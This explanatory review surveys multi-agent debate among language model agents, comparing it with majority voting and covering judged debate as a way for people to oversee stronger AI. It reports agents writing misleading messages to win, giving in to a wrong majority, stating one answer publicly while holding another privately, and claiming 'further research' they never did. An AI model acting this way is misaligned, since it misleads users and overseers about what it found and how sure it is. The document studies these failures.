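# Debate between language model agents: whether it improves answers, and how disagreement is shown to users

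## How agents are made to debate, and where their disagreement can go

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer from several runs of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each run, called an agent, has its own prompt and conversation history. The agents first answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or another model then turns the revised answers into a single reply.

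Research on the method grew quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. It found no widely accepted definition of the method. Much of the research is about whether the exchange makes answers more accurate. A separate question is what happens to the agents' disagreement, since three agents may start with three different answers and the user may read only one, with no sign that there were others.

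### One question, three agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example. Each face of a cube has a positive whole number, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to choose the sum of the six face numbers from four options: 18, 13, 1001 and 31. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the answer is 7 + 11 + 13, or 31.

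Three agents first answer alone. They use the same model and prompt, but the model generates text partly at random, so their answers can differ. In the example, the answers are 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote at this point would have no winner.

Next, a program copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' conversations and asks each agent, in view of these, "can you give an updated response". Each agent then writes a new answer, and in the example all three now give 31. With more rounds, the program would copy the new answers across and ask again.

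When agents still disagree after the last round, the system needs a rule for reaching a final answer. Of the 97 designs in which Motger and colleagues found a formal rule, 46.4% took a majority vote and 20.6% kept the agents talking until they all agreed or reached a round limit. Others give the debate transcript to a judge model.

Finally, a model called the synthesizer reads the agents' outputs and writes the reply that the user sees. One moderator prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tells a model to choose the most likely answer when the agents have failed to agree, and to "End with the final answer only and a confidence score". A user of that system would learn nothing about the other answers beyond what the score happens to reflect.

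Most designs stay close to this pattern. In the survey, 81.5% of designs used uniform panels, where all agents ran on one model, and 27.8% used mixed panels, where agents ran on different models (some studies tried both).

### The other kind of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), published five years before the cube example, proposed a different kind of debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In this procedure, called judged debate, two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains what its opponent loses.

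Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but needs to be able to weigh the final point. The scheme works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this condition as an empirical question that can be tested in each setting.

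A mathematical example shows how a weak judge could check a strong agent. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous limit, and the judge cannot count them. The agent splits its total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and the opponent points out which. The agent then has to split that half again, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. In the idealised version, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that seem far beyond what the judge could solve or check alone. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy for debate with human judges, who are not algorithms.

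They also meant the game to train the agents. Once the agents had learned that honesty wins, a user could ask a question and read the opening answer without a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still describe judged debate as an oversight tool, with a human or a weaker model as judge, and they call the experimental results since 2018 mixed.

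The two procedures differ most clearly in how they treat an agent that changes its answer. In judged debate, that agent loses. If an agent that proposed Alaska switches to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues would have the judge rule for the opponent's answer, Bali, since it was evidently enough to defeat Alaska. In multi-agent debate, agents are prompted to revise their answers.

So "adversarial" properly describes judged debate, but only some versions of multi-agent debate. Some designs cast one agent as an angel and another as a devil, or as prosecution and defence, but 53.6% of the designs in the survey gave the agents no persona beyond the task itself. Du and colleagues only asked their agents to take each other's answers into account, and found them rather "agreeable". In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish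 two older forms, competitive and consensus-seeking debate, from their own collaborative version. They found that competing agents produced misleading messages in order to win, while consensus-seeking agents dropped informative disagreements too early. The collaborative version did better on tasks such as finding errors. A result for one form of debate therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

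### Better than what?

Whether debate improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. Three agents with one exchange write six answers in total and read each other's work before writing the last three, which takes more computation than one agent answering once. Four comparisons are common, and each rules out a different explanation for a gain in accuracy.

The easiest baseline to beat is one answer from one agent. Beating it shows that six answers, used in some way, are better than one, but it doesn't show whether the exchange between agents contributed to the improvement.

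In self-correction, one agent revises its own answer over several rounds without seeing any other agent's. If debate produces better answers than self-correction, revision alone doesn't fully explain the improvement, and the other agents' answers probably contributed.

In a majority vote, the agents answer independently, without debating, and the most frequent answer is chosen. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treat this as a debate with zero rounds. This framing is useful because the difference between the votes before and after a debate shows what the debate added. They attribute most of debate's gain to the vote.

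The most demanding condition is to give every method the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. A single agent can then reason for longer, using the tokens that the panel would have used for discussion. Motger and colleagues report that studies rarely give performance together with token use, so readers cannot make this comparison for much of the literature. Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, self-correction and, on some tasks, a vote, but acknowledged that debate uses more computation.

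A debate can score ten points higher than a single answer and still score lower than a vote among the same agents. Someone advertising debate could truthfully report only the first comparison.

### The vote, worked by hand

The vote is a stronger rival than it looks. Take a yes-or-no question and five agents, each right 60% of the time, whose errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

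- exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.3456
- exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.2592
- all five: 0.6⁵ = 0.0778

The sum is 0.6826, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time, a gain of eight points without any exchange between the agents. With 25 such agents, the figure would be about 85%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

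The same arithmetic gives the chance that the agents disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, look at the vote from the user's side. For K agents, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of at least one dissenting vote is 1 − pᴷ − qᴷ. For the five agents above that is 91.2%. Disagreement is the normal condition of this panel, even though every assumption favours it. How the five split also matters a good deal:

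| Split among the five | How often it occurs | How often the majority is then right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 77.1% |
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 60.0% |

An answer that wins by three votes to two is no more reliable than a single agent's answer. A user who sees only the winning answer cannot tell whether the vote was that close or unanimous.

All these figures assume that the agents err independently, meaning that on a given question, one agent's error does not make another's more likely. Suppose instead that a model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Five agents running on it are each right 60% of the time, as before, but they always agree, so their majority is also right 60% of the time and their unanimity adds no evidence that an answer is correct. Real uniform panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Sasahara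 and colleagues point out that repeated answers from one model to one question can be independent draws, but if the model is right less than half the time on that question, more draws make a wrong majority more likely.

Panels of different models escape this less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If their errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs. Kohli put this into a standard formula for effective sample size, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), and found that the nine models carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed,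 they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be interpretations the models have in common. That explanation is weaker for multiple-choice questions on law, where models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

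Yet on 98.4% of those questions, at least one model had the right answer. The best argument for debate is that a vote discards a correct minority answer, whereas agents that read each other's reasoning might adopt it. Agents that start with the correct answer might also abandon it, because their votes are no longer independent after they read each other's answers.

### Where the disagreement sits

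Disagreement can exist in five places, and it can disappear between any of them and the next.

Disagreement can also remain inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located", which don't name the country. After an agent had answered correctly, scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong capital, and some agents went along. Ni and Zou then examined the model's internal activity at the point where the new answer began. In three of four models, agents that had given in still carried a clear trace of the original country, which nobody had written down. Ni and Zou describe this as a represented premise rather than a belief.

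Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent the same question twice per round, once for a statement that the other agents would read and once in an isolated query, where they told the agent that nobody would see its reply. An agent withholds dissent when it states the majority's answer but gives a different one privately. To measure this, they use the private answer from the previous round, so that it precedes the majority the agent is responding to. They, too, decline to say that the private answer is what a model believes.

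Other agents can first see a disagreement in an agent's statement. The transcript keeps the statements from every round, so it can include answers that no longer appear in the last one. In the cube example, the transcript contains three answers, but only one remains in the last round.

Disagreement can also disappear in the final text, even when the model writing it can recognise the conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports on models that had to follow two incompatible personas at once. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the personas could be reconciled, compared with 22% of ordinary answers. In another 36% of ordinary answers, they mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible. The study bears on debate only by analogy, because each model was given conflicting instructions rather than the answers of conflicting agents.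 But a synthesizer also has to deliver an answer, and it isn't required to mention a conflict unless its prompt includes that instruction.

### How much the user sees

Designers of a debate system can show the user more or less of what happened. For the cube question, the options would look like this:

| What the interface shows | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 |
| A signal that agents differed | 31, with a note that the agents did not agree at first |
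| A summary of the differences | 31, with a line saying that the first answers were 18, 1001 and 31 |
| Answers side by side | The three agents' answers, each with its reasoning |
| The full transcript | Both rounds, including every revision |

How much disagreement users see depends as much on which round is shown as on the format. First-round answers placed side by side show a panel split three ways, while last-round answers in the same display show full agreement. Even a full transcript contains only what agents stated, so it cannot reveal dissent they withheld or anything else that stayed inside the model. Commercial products differ widely in what they show. xAI's Grok 4.20 encrypts its agents' discussion, while Microsoft's Copilot Researcher and the search service Perplexity show users where models differ.

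Sasahara and colleagues warn that showing users a split can make a sound majority look doubtful, and users may then discard a good answer. Unanimity can instead encourage overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, especially when one's own first answer was right. They propose comparing several displays, including the individual verdicts, the verdicts with the vote margin and a confidence estimate, and a single reconciled answer with the full panel still available to view. They leave the choice to experiment, except that if a minority answer points to a potentially serious risk, they say the warning should stay visible whatever the majority concluded.

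## The 2023 experiment that made debate a popular method

Du and colleagues put the first version of their study online in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took the idea from *The Society of Mind*, in which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes a mind as many simple parts working together. Their method needed no training and no access to a model's internals, so anyone who could send text to a chatbot could repeat it, which probably helped it spread. According to Motger and colleagues, the field has since settled on a narrow design: every agent reads every other agent's answer word for word, memory is short, and a vote usually decides the outcome. Researchers adopted this design, which is very nearly the 2023 procedure, by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

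In 2024, Du and colleagues published a revised conference version with stronger comparisons. The figures below come from that version except where the first one differs.

### The procedure

The main experiments used three agents, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. The debates followed the same procedure as the cube example. On arithmetic questions, such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, each agent received the other two agents' answers with the request "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" The wording varied slightly by task. If the agents still differed after the last round, the program took the majority answer. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round one, so their standard two rounds contain a single exchange.

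A longer example, with two agents and three rounds, shows how an agent uses what it reads. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent immediately found the correct total, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other reached 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached 595 only after a second reading.

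### Six tasks and four methods

Three tasks tested reasoning. The agents did arithmetic with six random numbers, solved school word problems from the GSM8K collection, and chose White's 14th move in games between chess grandmasters. The other three tested factual accuracy. The agents wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, and named a legal move in a chess game.

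| Task | Test size | One agent | Self-correction | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 100 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 100 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess, quality of move (engine score) | 300 | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 524 people | 66.0 | 68.3 | none | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 100 | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Chess, legal move (%) | 100 | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

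Debate scored highest on all six tasks. Self-correction did worse than a single answer on GSM8K and MMLU. The biography task has no voting result because a program can't count votes over free text. ChatGPT graded the biographies against facts from Wikipedia, and a human check of 100 of its judgements found 93 correct.

The 2023 version of the paper reported voting results only for the reasoning tasks, and voting scored 69.0% on arithmetic. In the 2024 version, six agents voted, to match the six answers that three agents write in two rounds of debate. Voting then scored 75.0% on arithmetic, which cut debate's lead from 12.8 percentage points to 6.8. On the four tasks with both a voting result and a percentage score, voting alone achieved 42% to 54% of debate's gain over a single agent.

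The remaining gain was measured on few questions. Debate's four-point lead on GSM8K is four problems out of 100, and the standard error on each score is nearly four points. Du and colleagues addressed this concern by repeating the test on two more samples of GSM8K, where debate beat the vote by five and eight points. Across the three samples, debate averaged 83.3% and the vote 77.7%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the same prompts and model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Debate scored 83.2%, almost the same as the average above, but a vote over six answers scored 85.3%. The two groups' results therefore differ mainly on the vote. The result from the larger sample is more reliable, at least for this task.

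### More agents and more rounds

On arithmetic, accuracy rose with every agent added and with every extra round. The most demanding comparison in the 2024 version set ten debating agents, who wrote 20 answers over two rounds, against a vote among 50 agents:

| Task | Vote, 50 agents | Debate, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| GSM8K | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 67.0% | 71.0% |

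This is the best evidence in the study that the exchange added something a vote could not, since the debaters scored higher with fewer than half as many answers. But they also had far more to read, because each of the ten agents read nine other answers before revising, for a total of 90 readings per question. The gains from adding debaters or voters also depended on the task. On MMLU, ten debaters did no better than three (71.0% against 71.1%), and 50 voters did no better than six.

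Other changes helped a little. When a model first condensed the other agents' answers into one summary, debate accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.0% to 87.0%. Telling the agents to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised accuracy on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2%.

### Wrong at the start, right at the end

Some debates ended on an answer that no agent had given at first. When asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26, three agents answered 236, −214 and 210. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 160, which a vote over their first answers could not have produced. Du and colleagues concluded that debate does more than amplify a correct answer that one agent already has, and they credited the agents' criticism of each other's reasoning.

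In a similar case from the paper, ChatGPT debated Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They had to work out how long it takes Carla to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if a forced restart at 40% takes 20 minutes and she then has to begin the download again. Bard answered 100 minutes and ChatGPT 120. Both had noted that the download starts over, but counted only part of the file for the second attempt. On its next turn, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the first attempt, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and reached the correct answer of 160. On 20 math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 in debate.

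Wrong answers can help in this way because they come with partly correct reasoning. When Du and colleagues had agents share only their final answers, debate's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, slightly below a single agent's score.

Some of the improvement may come simply from giving agents a second try. A model that gets two thirds of its arithmetic problems right will often succeed on a second try, whether or not it has seen other agents' answers. Du and colleagues partly tested this with a group of agents that each reviewed their own answer, without seeing the others', and then voted. That group scored four to six points below debate on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, so second tries do not account for the whole gain. Du and colleagues also report "many cases" in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate reached the right one,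 but they give no count, and they show other debates that settled on a wrong answer. Their examples establish that such recoveries happen, but it is unclear how much these add to the scores after subtracting the correct answers that agents gave up.

### Agents that agree too easily

Du and colleagues changed how readily their agents gave up their own answers by changing a few words in the prompt. One prompt asked agents to update their answers "based off" the other agents' opinions. Another told them to use those opinions "as additional advice", which made them less likely to switch. After three rounds of debate on GSM8K, the rate of agreement was 96.1% with the first prompt and 92.3% with the second. Agents given the second prompt took longer to converge but ended with more correct answers.

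Agreement was high on every task, including those with low accuracy. On the legal-move task, the agents reached a consensus rate of 96.0%, but debate scored only 45.2%. Someone who saw only the last round would have seen the agents agree almost unanimously, even though they were wrong more often than not.

Agents seem to agree partly because of how companies train chatbots. Du and colleagues compared two versions of a small Llama model, one of which had been further trained on human ratings of its answers. After debating MMLU questions, agents using the untuned version agreed 74.3% of the time. Agents using the tuned version agreed 100% of the time and scored 47.7%. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) treated this tendency as sycophancy, or agreeing for the sake of harmony, and warned that it can lead agents to drop correct answers.

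The transcripts can make a change of answer look better supported than it was. Two agents disagreed about whether the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain or Cuba. Both then settled on Cuba "after further research", though they could consult only each other. Du and colleagues note that agents converge on one version of an uncertain fact whether or not it is correct. Agents were hard to persuade on facts that every copy of the model stated alike, so the researchers suggest that how easily an agent is persuaded might indicate how sure the model is. Asking agents for their confidence didn't work, because they reported high confidence in every answer.

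### Disagreement on instruction

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, started from the worry that a model working alone is too attached to its first answer. They observed that once a model has settled on an answer, further reflection rarely produces a new idea, even when the answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought".

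In one puzzle from the experiment, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius, and the model has to work out how many times the smaller circle turns. The answer is four. The larger circumference accounts for three turns, and the trip around the circle adds one more. It is tempting to leave out the extra turn and answer three. A model reviewing its own work had done this, and it kept its answer after checking the formula and finding it correct.

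In the debate procedure, one agent answers and a second is told, "You disagree with the affirmative side's points." After each round, a third agent acting as judge either picks an answer and ends the debate or lets it continue, up to a limit. On 200 counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a single plain answer, 27.5% with self-correction, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. The larger GPT-4, answering alone, scored 51.0%.

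The second agent's instruction was fixed, but a general prompt to both debaters set how much they should disagree. In a test on translating ambiguous Chinese sentences, the best setting was a moderate one, in which they didn't have to agree fully. Translations were worse when the prompt required disagreement on every point or full consensus. Human raters also scored translations lower with four debaters (3.49 out of 5) than with two (3.69), whereas adding debaters had improved results on Du and colleagues' arithmetic. Liang and colleagues attributed the decline to longer transcripts, which made agents lose track of what others had argued.

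When GPT-4 judged debates with one debater on each model, it favoured the GPT-4 debater whichever position that debater had to argue. Liang and colleagues read this as bias and advised against letting the judge share a model with only one of the debaters. But the verdicts might have been sound, since GPT-4 was the stronger model.

An agent assigned to contradict the first answer is well suited to questions designed to make that answer wrong, but it can make results worse on ordinary questions. When Du and colleagues ran this form of debate on their own tasks, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic and 46.0% on MMLU, well below a single agent. These results call for some caution because Du and colleagues were testing a rival method, and Liang and colleagues reported gains on GSM8K with their own setup. An independent comparison came a few months later.

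### How much the settings matter

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested both designs and a third debate method, ChatEval, against four alternatives without debate. They used GPT-3.5 and seven sets of questions, three of them medical. Even with the best settings for each method, a debate method came first on only one set, a chess task, and tied with a majority vote on counter-intuitive arithmetic. Medprompt did best overall and cost less than the leading debate setups. It shows the model worked examples, asks the question several times with the answer options in different orders, and combines the results.

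Settings that worked well for one kind of question often worked poorly for another. Smit and colleagues chose each method's settings on some datasets and tested them on others of the same type. On medical questions, every method except the one with an assigned opponent beat a single agent. On non-medical questions, a single agent beat every method except the majority vote and the one with an assigned opponent.

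How readily agents agreed mattered more than any other setting. Smit and colleagues added the line "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X. On a 376-question subset of MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, high values of X improved Liang and colleagues' design by about 15% and Du and colleagues' by about 5%, while ChatEval hardly changed. At 90%, the design with an assigned opponent went from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of Medprompt. On counter-intuitive arithmetic, however, agents did better when told to disagree.

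Smit and colleagues take this as a sign that debate has potential but is hard to tune. However, the best setup is weak support for arguing, because it tells the opponent to agree 90% of the time. They also chose the 90% setting using part of MedQA before reporting the result for the whole. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model, so a user with a new model or a new type of question would have to search for good settings again, using questions with known answers.

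### What the early studies left open

None of the three studies compared debate with other methods using equal computation. The comparison with the six-agent vote came closest. On arithmetic, the vote generated 564 tokens per question and debate 548, but on choosing chess moves, the vote generated 49 and debate about 200. These counts also leave out the tokens that agents read, which add heavily to debate's computation. None of the studies let a single agent reason with as many tokens as the whole panel used. Some later studies with stricter tests, including *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), found that debate did worse.

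The first version of Du and colleagues' paper compared debate with voting on only half of its tasks. Liang and colleagues included voting on their puzzles but reported token use only for debate, self-correction and a single answer. Only later work measured how much of debate's gain comes from voting alone.

Almost all the evidence also came from GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4, and there debate beat the vote by 88% to 84% on MMLU and by 56% to 45% on a set of harder mathematics problems. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not yet exist. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) has since retested both designs on newer models. Agents that read each other's answers and revised their own still beat a single agent on most datasets. The design with an assigned opponent did worse, sometimes scoring below a single agent.

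## Debate compared with a simple vote

Voting alone gave roughly half of debate's gain over a single agent in Du and colleagues' figures. Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate directly by taking one vote before the debate and another after it.

A debate starts with the agents' first answers, so a vote over those answers always takes less computation than the full debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that if the debate scores lower than the vote, too little computation can't be the reason.

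### Seven benchmarks, nine debates

Each panel had five agents running the same small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They answered 100 arithmetic questions, 300 math word problems from GSM8K, 272 questions on professional medicine and 126 on formal logic. They also completed three other tasks of 300 questions each. In HellaSwag, they chose the most plausible continuation of a text; in CommonsenseQA, they answered everyday questions; and in HH-RLHF, they judged which of two texts was more helpful or less harmful.

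Choi and colleagues tried three layouts. In the full layout, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In the centralised layout, one agent reads all the answers and writes the update. Each debate ran for two, three or five rounds, not counting the first answers.

| Average accuracy over seven tasks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
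|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Full debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralised debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote had the highest average for both models, above even the best of nine debates. In the full and sparse layouts, accuracy fell as debates went on. Centralised debate did worse than a single agent at every length.

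For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematics tasks. Voting got 99 of the 100 arithmetic questions right, while the nine debates got between 43 and 84. On the other five tasks, the two-round full debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. All nine debates beat the vote on professional medicine (80.5% to 81.6%, against 79.4%) and on CommonsenseQA (83.3% to 85.7%, against 83.0%). The margins are small, at most six of the 272 medicine questions and eight of the 300 CommonsenseQA questions. Choi and colleagues don't report how much either method's results vary over repeated runs.

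With Llama, the vote's advantage was more consistent across tasks. The vote beat every debate on five of the seven tasks. Debate was ahead by one question on formal logic and by up to four points on HH-RLHF, where the vote scored 49.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The ranking also depends on how a program finds the final answer in an agent's text. Choi and colleagues told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K, Qwen then scored 87.1% alone, 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with a vote. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study, it scored 66.2% alone, 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with a vote. Choi and colleagues suspect that extraction errors explain part of the advantage that earlier studies found for debate. Such errors probably don't fully explain the 2023 results, but they are a good reason to distrust small differences between studies.

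### Larger models, personas and summaries

With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, while both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, debate scored within about one point of the vote after one round, but scored lower than the vote on three of the four after three rounds.

Choi and colleagues also tested agents they call heterogeneous, though these all ran on one model and differed only in their assigned personas. On GSM8K, a panel of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. On professional medicine, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist scored higher by debating (up to 84.2%) than by voting (82.4%).

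Summaries of news articles can't be put to a vote, so the comparison used the best agent in each round. Its word overlap with a reference summary was 27.6% without debate and 28.3% after three rounds. The test covered only 30 articles and word overlap is a crude measure, so this is weak evidence on whether debate improves writing.

### Why an exchange might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation that treats each agent as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. They call this probability the agent's belief, though it only describes how likely the agent is to give an answer. Formally, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from it, then draws an answer using those probabilities.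 Over many such draws, each answer comes up in proportion to its count.

In a debate, the agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. Suppose that five identical agents all start with counts of (3, 2). After the exchange, each has ten counts, and its belief depends on how many of the five answers were right:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
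|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |

A single debate can therefore move the agents towards the right answer or away from it. But the average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6, the same as the agents' initial belief.

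To prove this in general, suppose an agent has S counts in total and pS of them support the right answer, so its belief in that answer is p. If it reads N answers, each right with probability p, it adds N counts, of which Np on average go to the right answer. Its expected new belief is (pS + Np) / (S + N), which equals p. The same holds in every later round, so the belief is a martingale. This means its expected next value always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

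The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the final vote can be slightly less accurate after an exchange. In the example, a vote over the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. Applying the same voting formula to each row of the table and averaging gives 66.7% for a vote after one exchange. The agents have all read the same five answers, so an unusually good or bad set sways them all in the same direction, and their errors cancel out less.

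The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Agents may not meet it if each reads only some of the others, or if they run on different models.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the five agents' average accuracy, before any vote, over five rounds. On professional medicine, Qwen's agents stayed at about 80% throughout. On formal logic, they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which does not fit the prediction well. The tracking also seems to start too late. On arithmetic, the agents averaged 54.0% in round one, although the same model scored 81.4% alone. If round one means the first exchange, as the numbering elsewhere in the study suggests, accuracy had already dropped sharply before the flat stretch began, which would not be expected of a martingale.

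### Do agents only count?

The proof assumes that an agent adds one count for each answer, regardless of the argument behind it, so a careful derivation and a bare guess would have the same influence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, build on this theory but list the reduction to "simple counting" among its limitations.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read. Suppose that, in the example above, each agent adds one extra count for the answer its own critique supports. If the critique picks the right answer 80% of the time, expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 3 + 0.8) / 11, or about 0.62. If the critique is right 60% of the time, expected belief stays at 0.6, and if it is right less often, expected belief falls. On this view, debate helps when agents are better at judging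 arguments than at answering the question.

Flat average accuracy doesn't show whether agents do this, because corrections and new errors may balance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula that doesn't assume counting. Let a be the share of wrong agents that become right in a round, and b the share of right agents that become wrong. Accuracy falls if it is already above a / (a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain six points in one round, while agents that start at 90% lose six. The formula treats both rates as fixed, which is also a simplification, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that, across 62 sets of questions, debate tended to help more on the harder ones.

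Some results suggest that agents use more than how many agents gave each answer. Du and colleagues' agents did worse when they shared answers without reasoning. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested small open models and found that 7.6% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right during debate and 4.0% from right to wrong. Under a martingale, those rates should be about equal. Results also depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), agents on Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, much as the theory predicts, but agents on the newer Qwen3-4B gained over several rounds.

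Other evidence suggests that agents get little from each other's reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates among five agents on Llama-3.1-8B, using 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In a control condition, he replaced each message from another agent with one about an unrelated question. Accuracy was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. Counting alone doesn't quite explain this, since agents that blindly counted irrelevant answers should have done much worse. The agents seem to have ignored messages that were obviously about something else, but the relevant messages hardly helped them.

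Agents can also be very reluctant to leave a majority. In another of his tests, each agent saw clues that favoured a wrong candidate, plus a few of the clues that favoured the right one. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, it switched 4.4% of the time after reading their messages and 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant messages instead. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) notes earlier findings that agents sometimes keep a wrong answer despite a correct counterargument, and that an eloquent agent with a wrong answer can win others over.

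The martingale result is therefore best read as a baseline. It shows that exchanging answers does not improve them unless something favours right answers over wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a rival theory, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote.

### Attempts to favour the right answer

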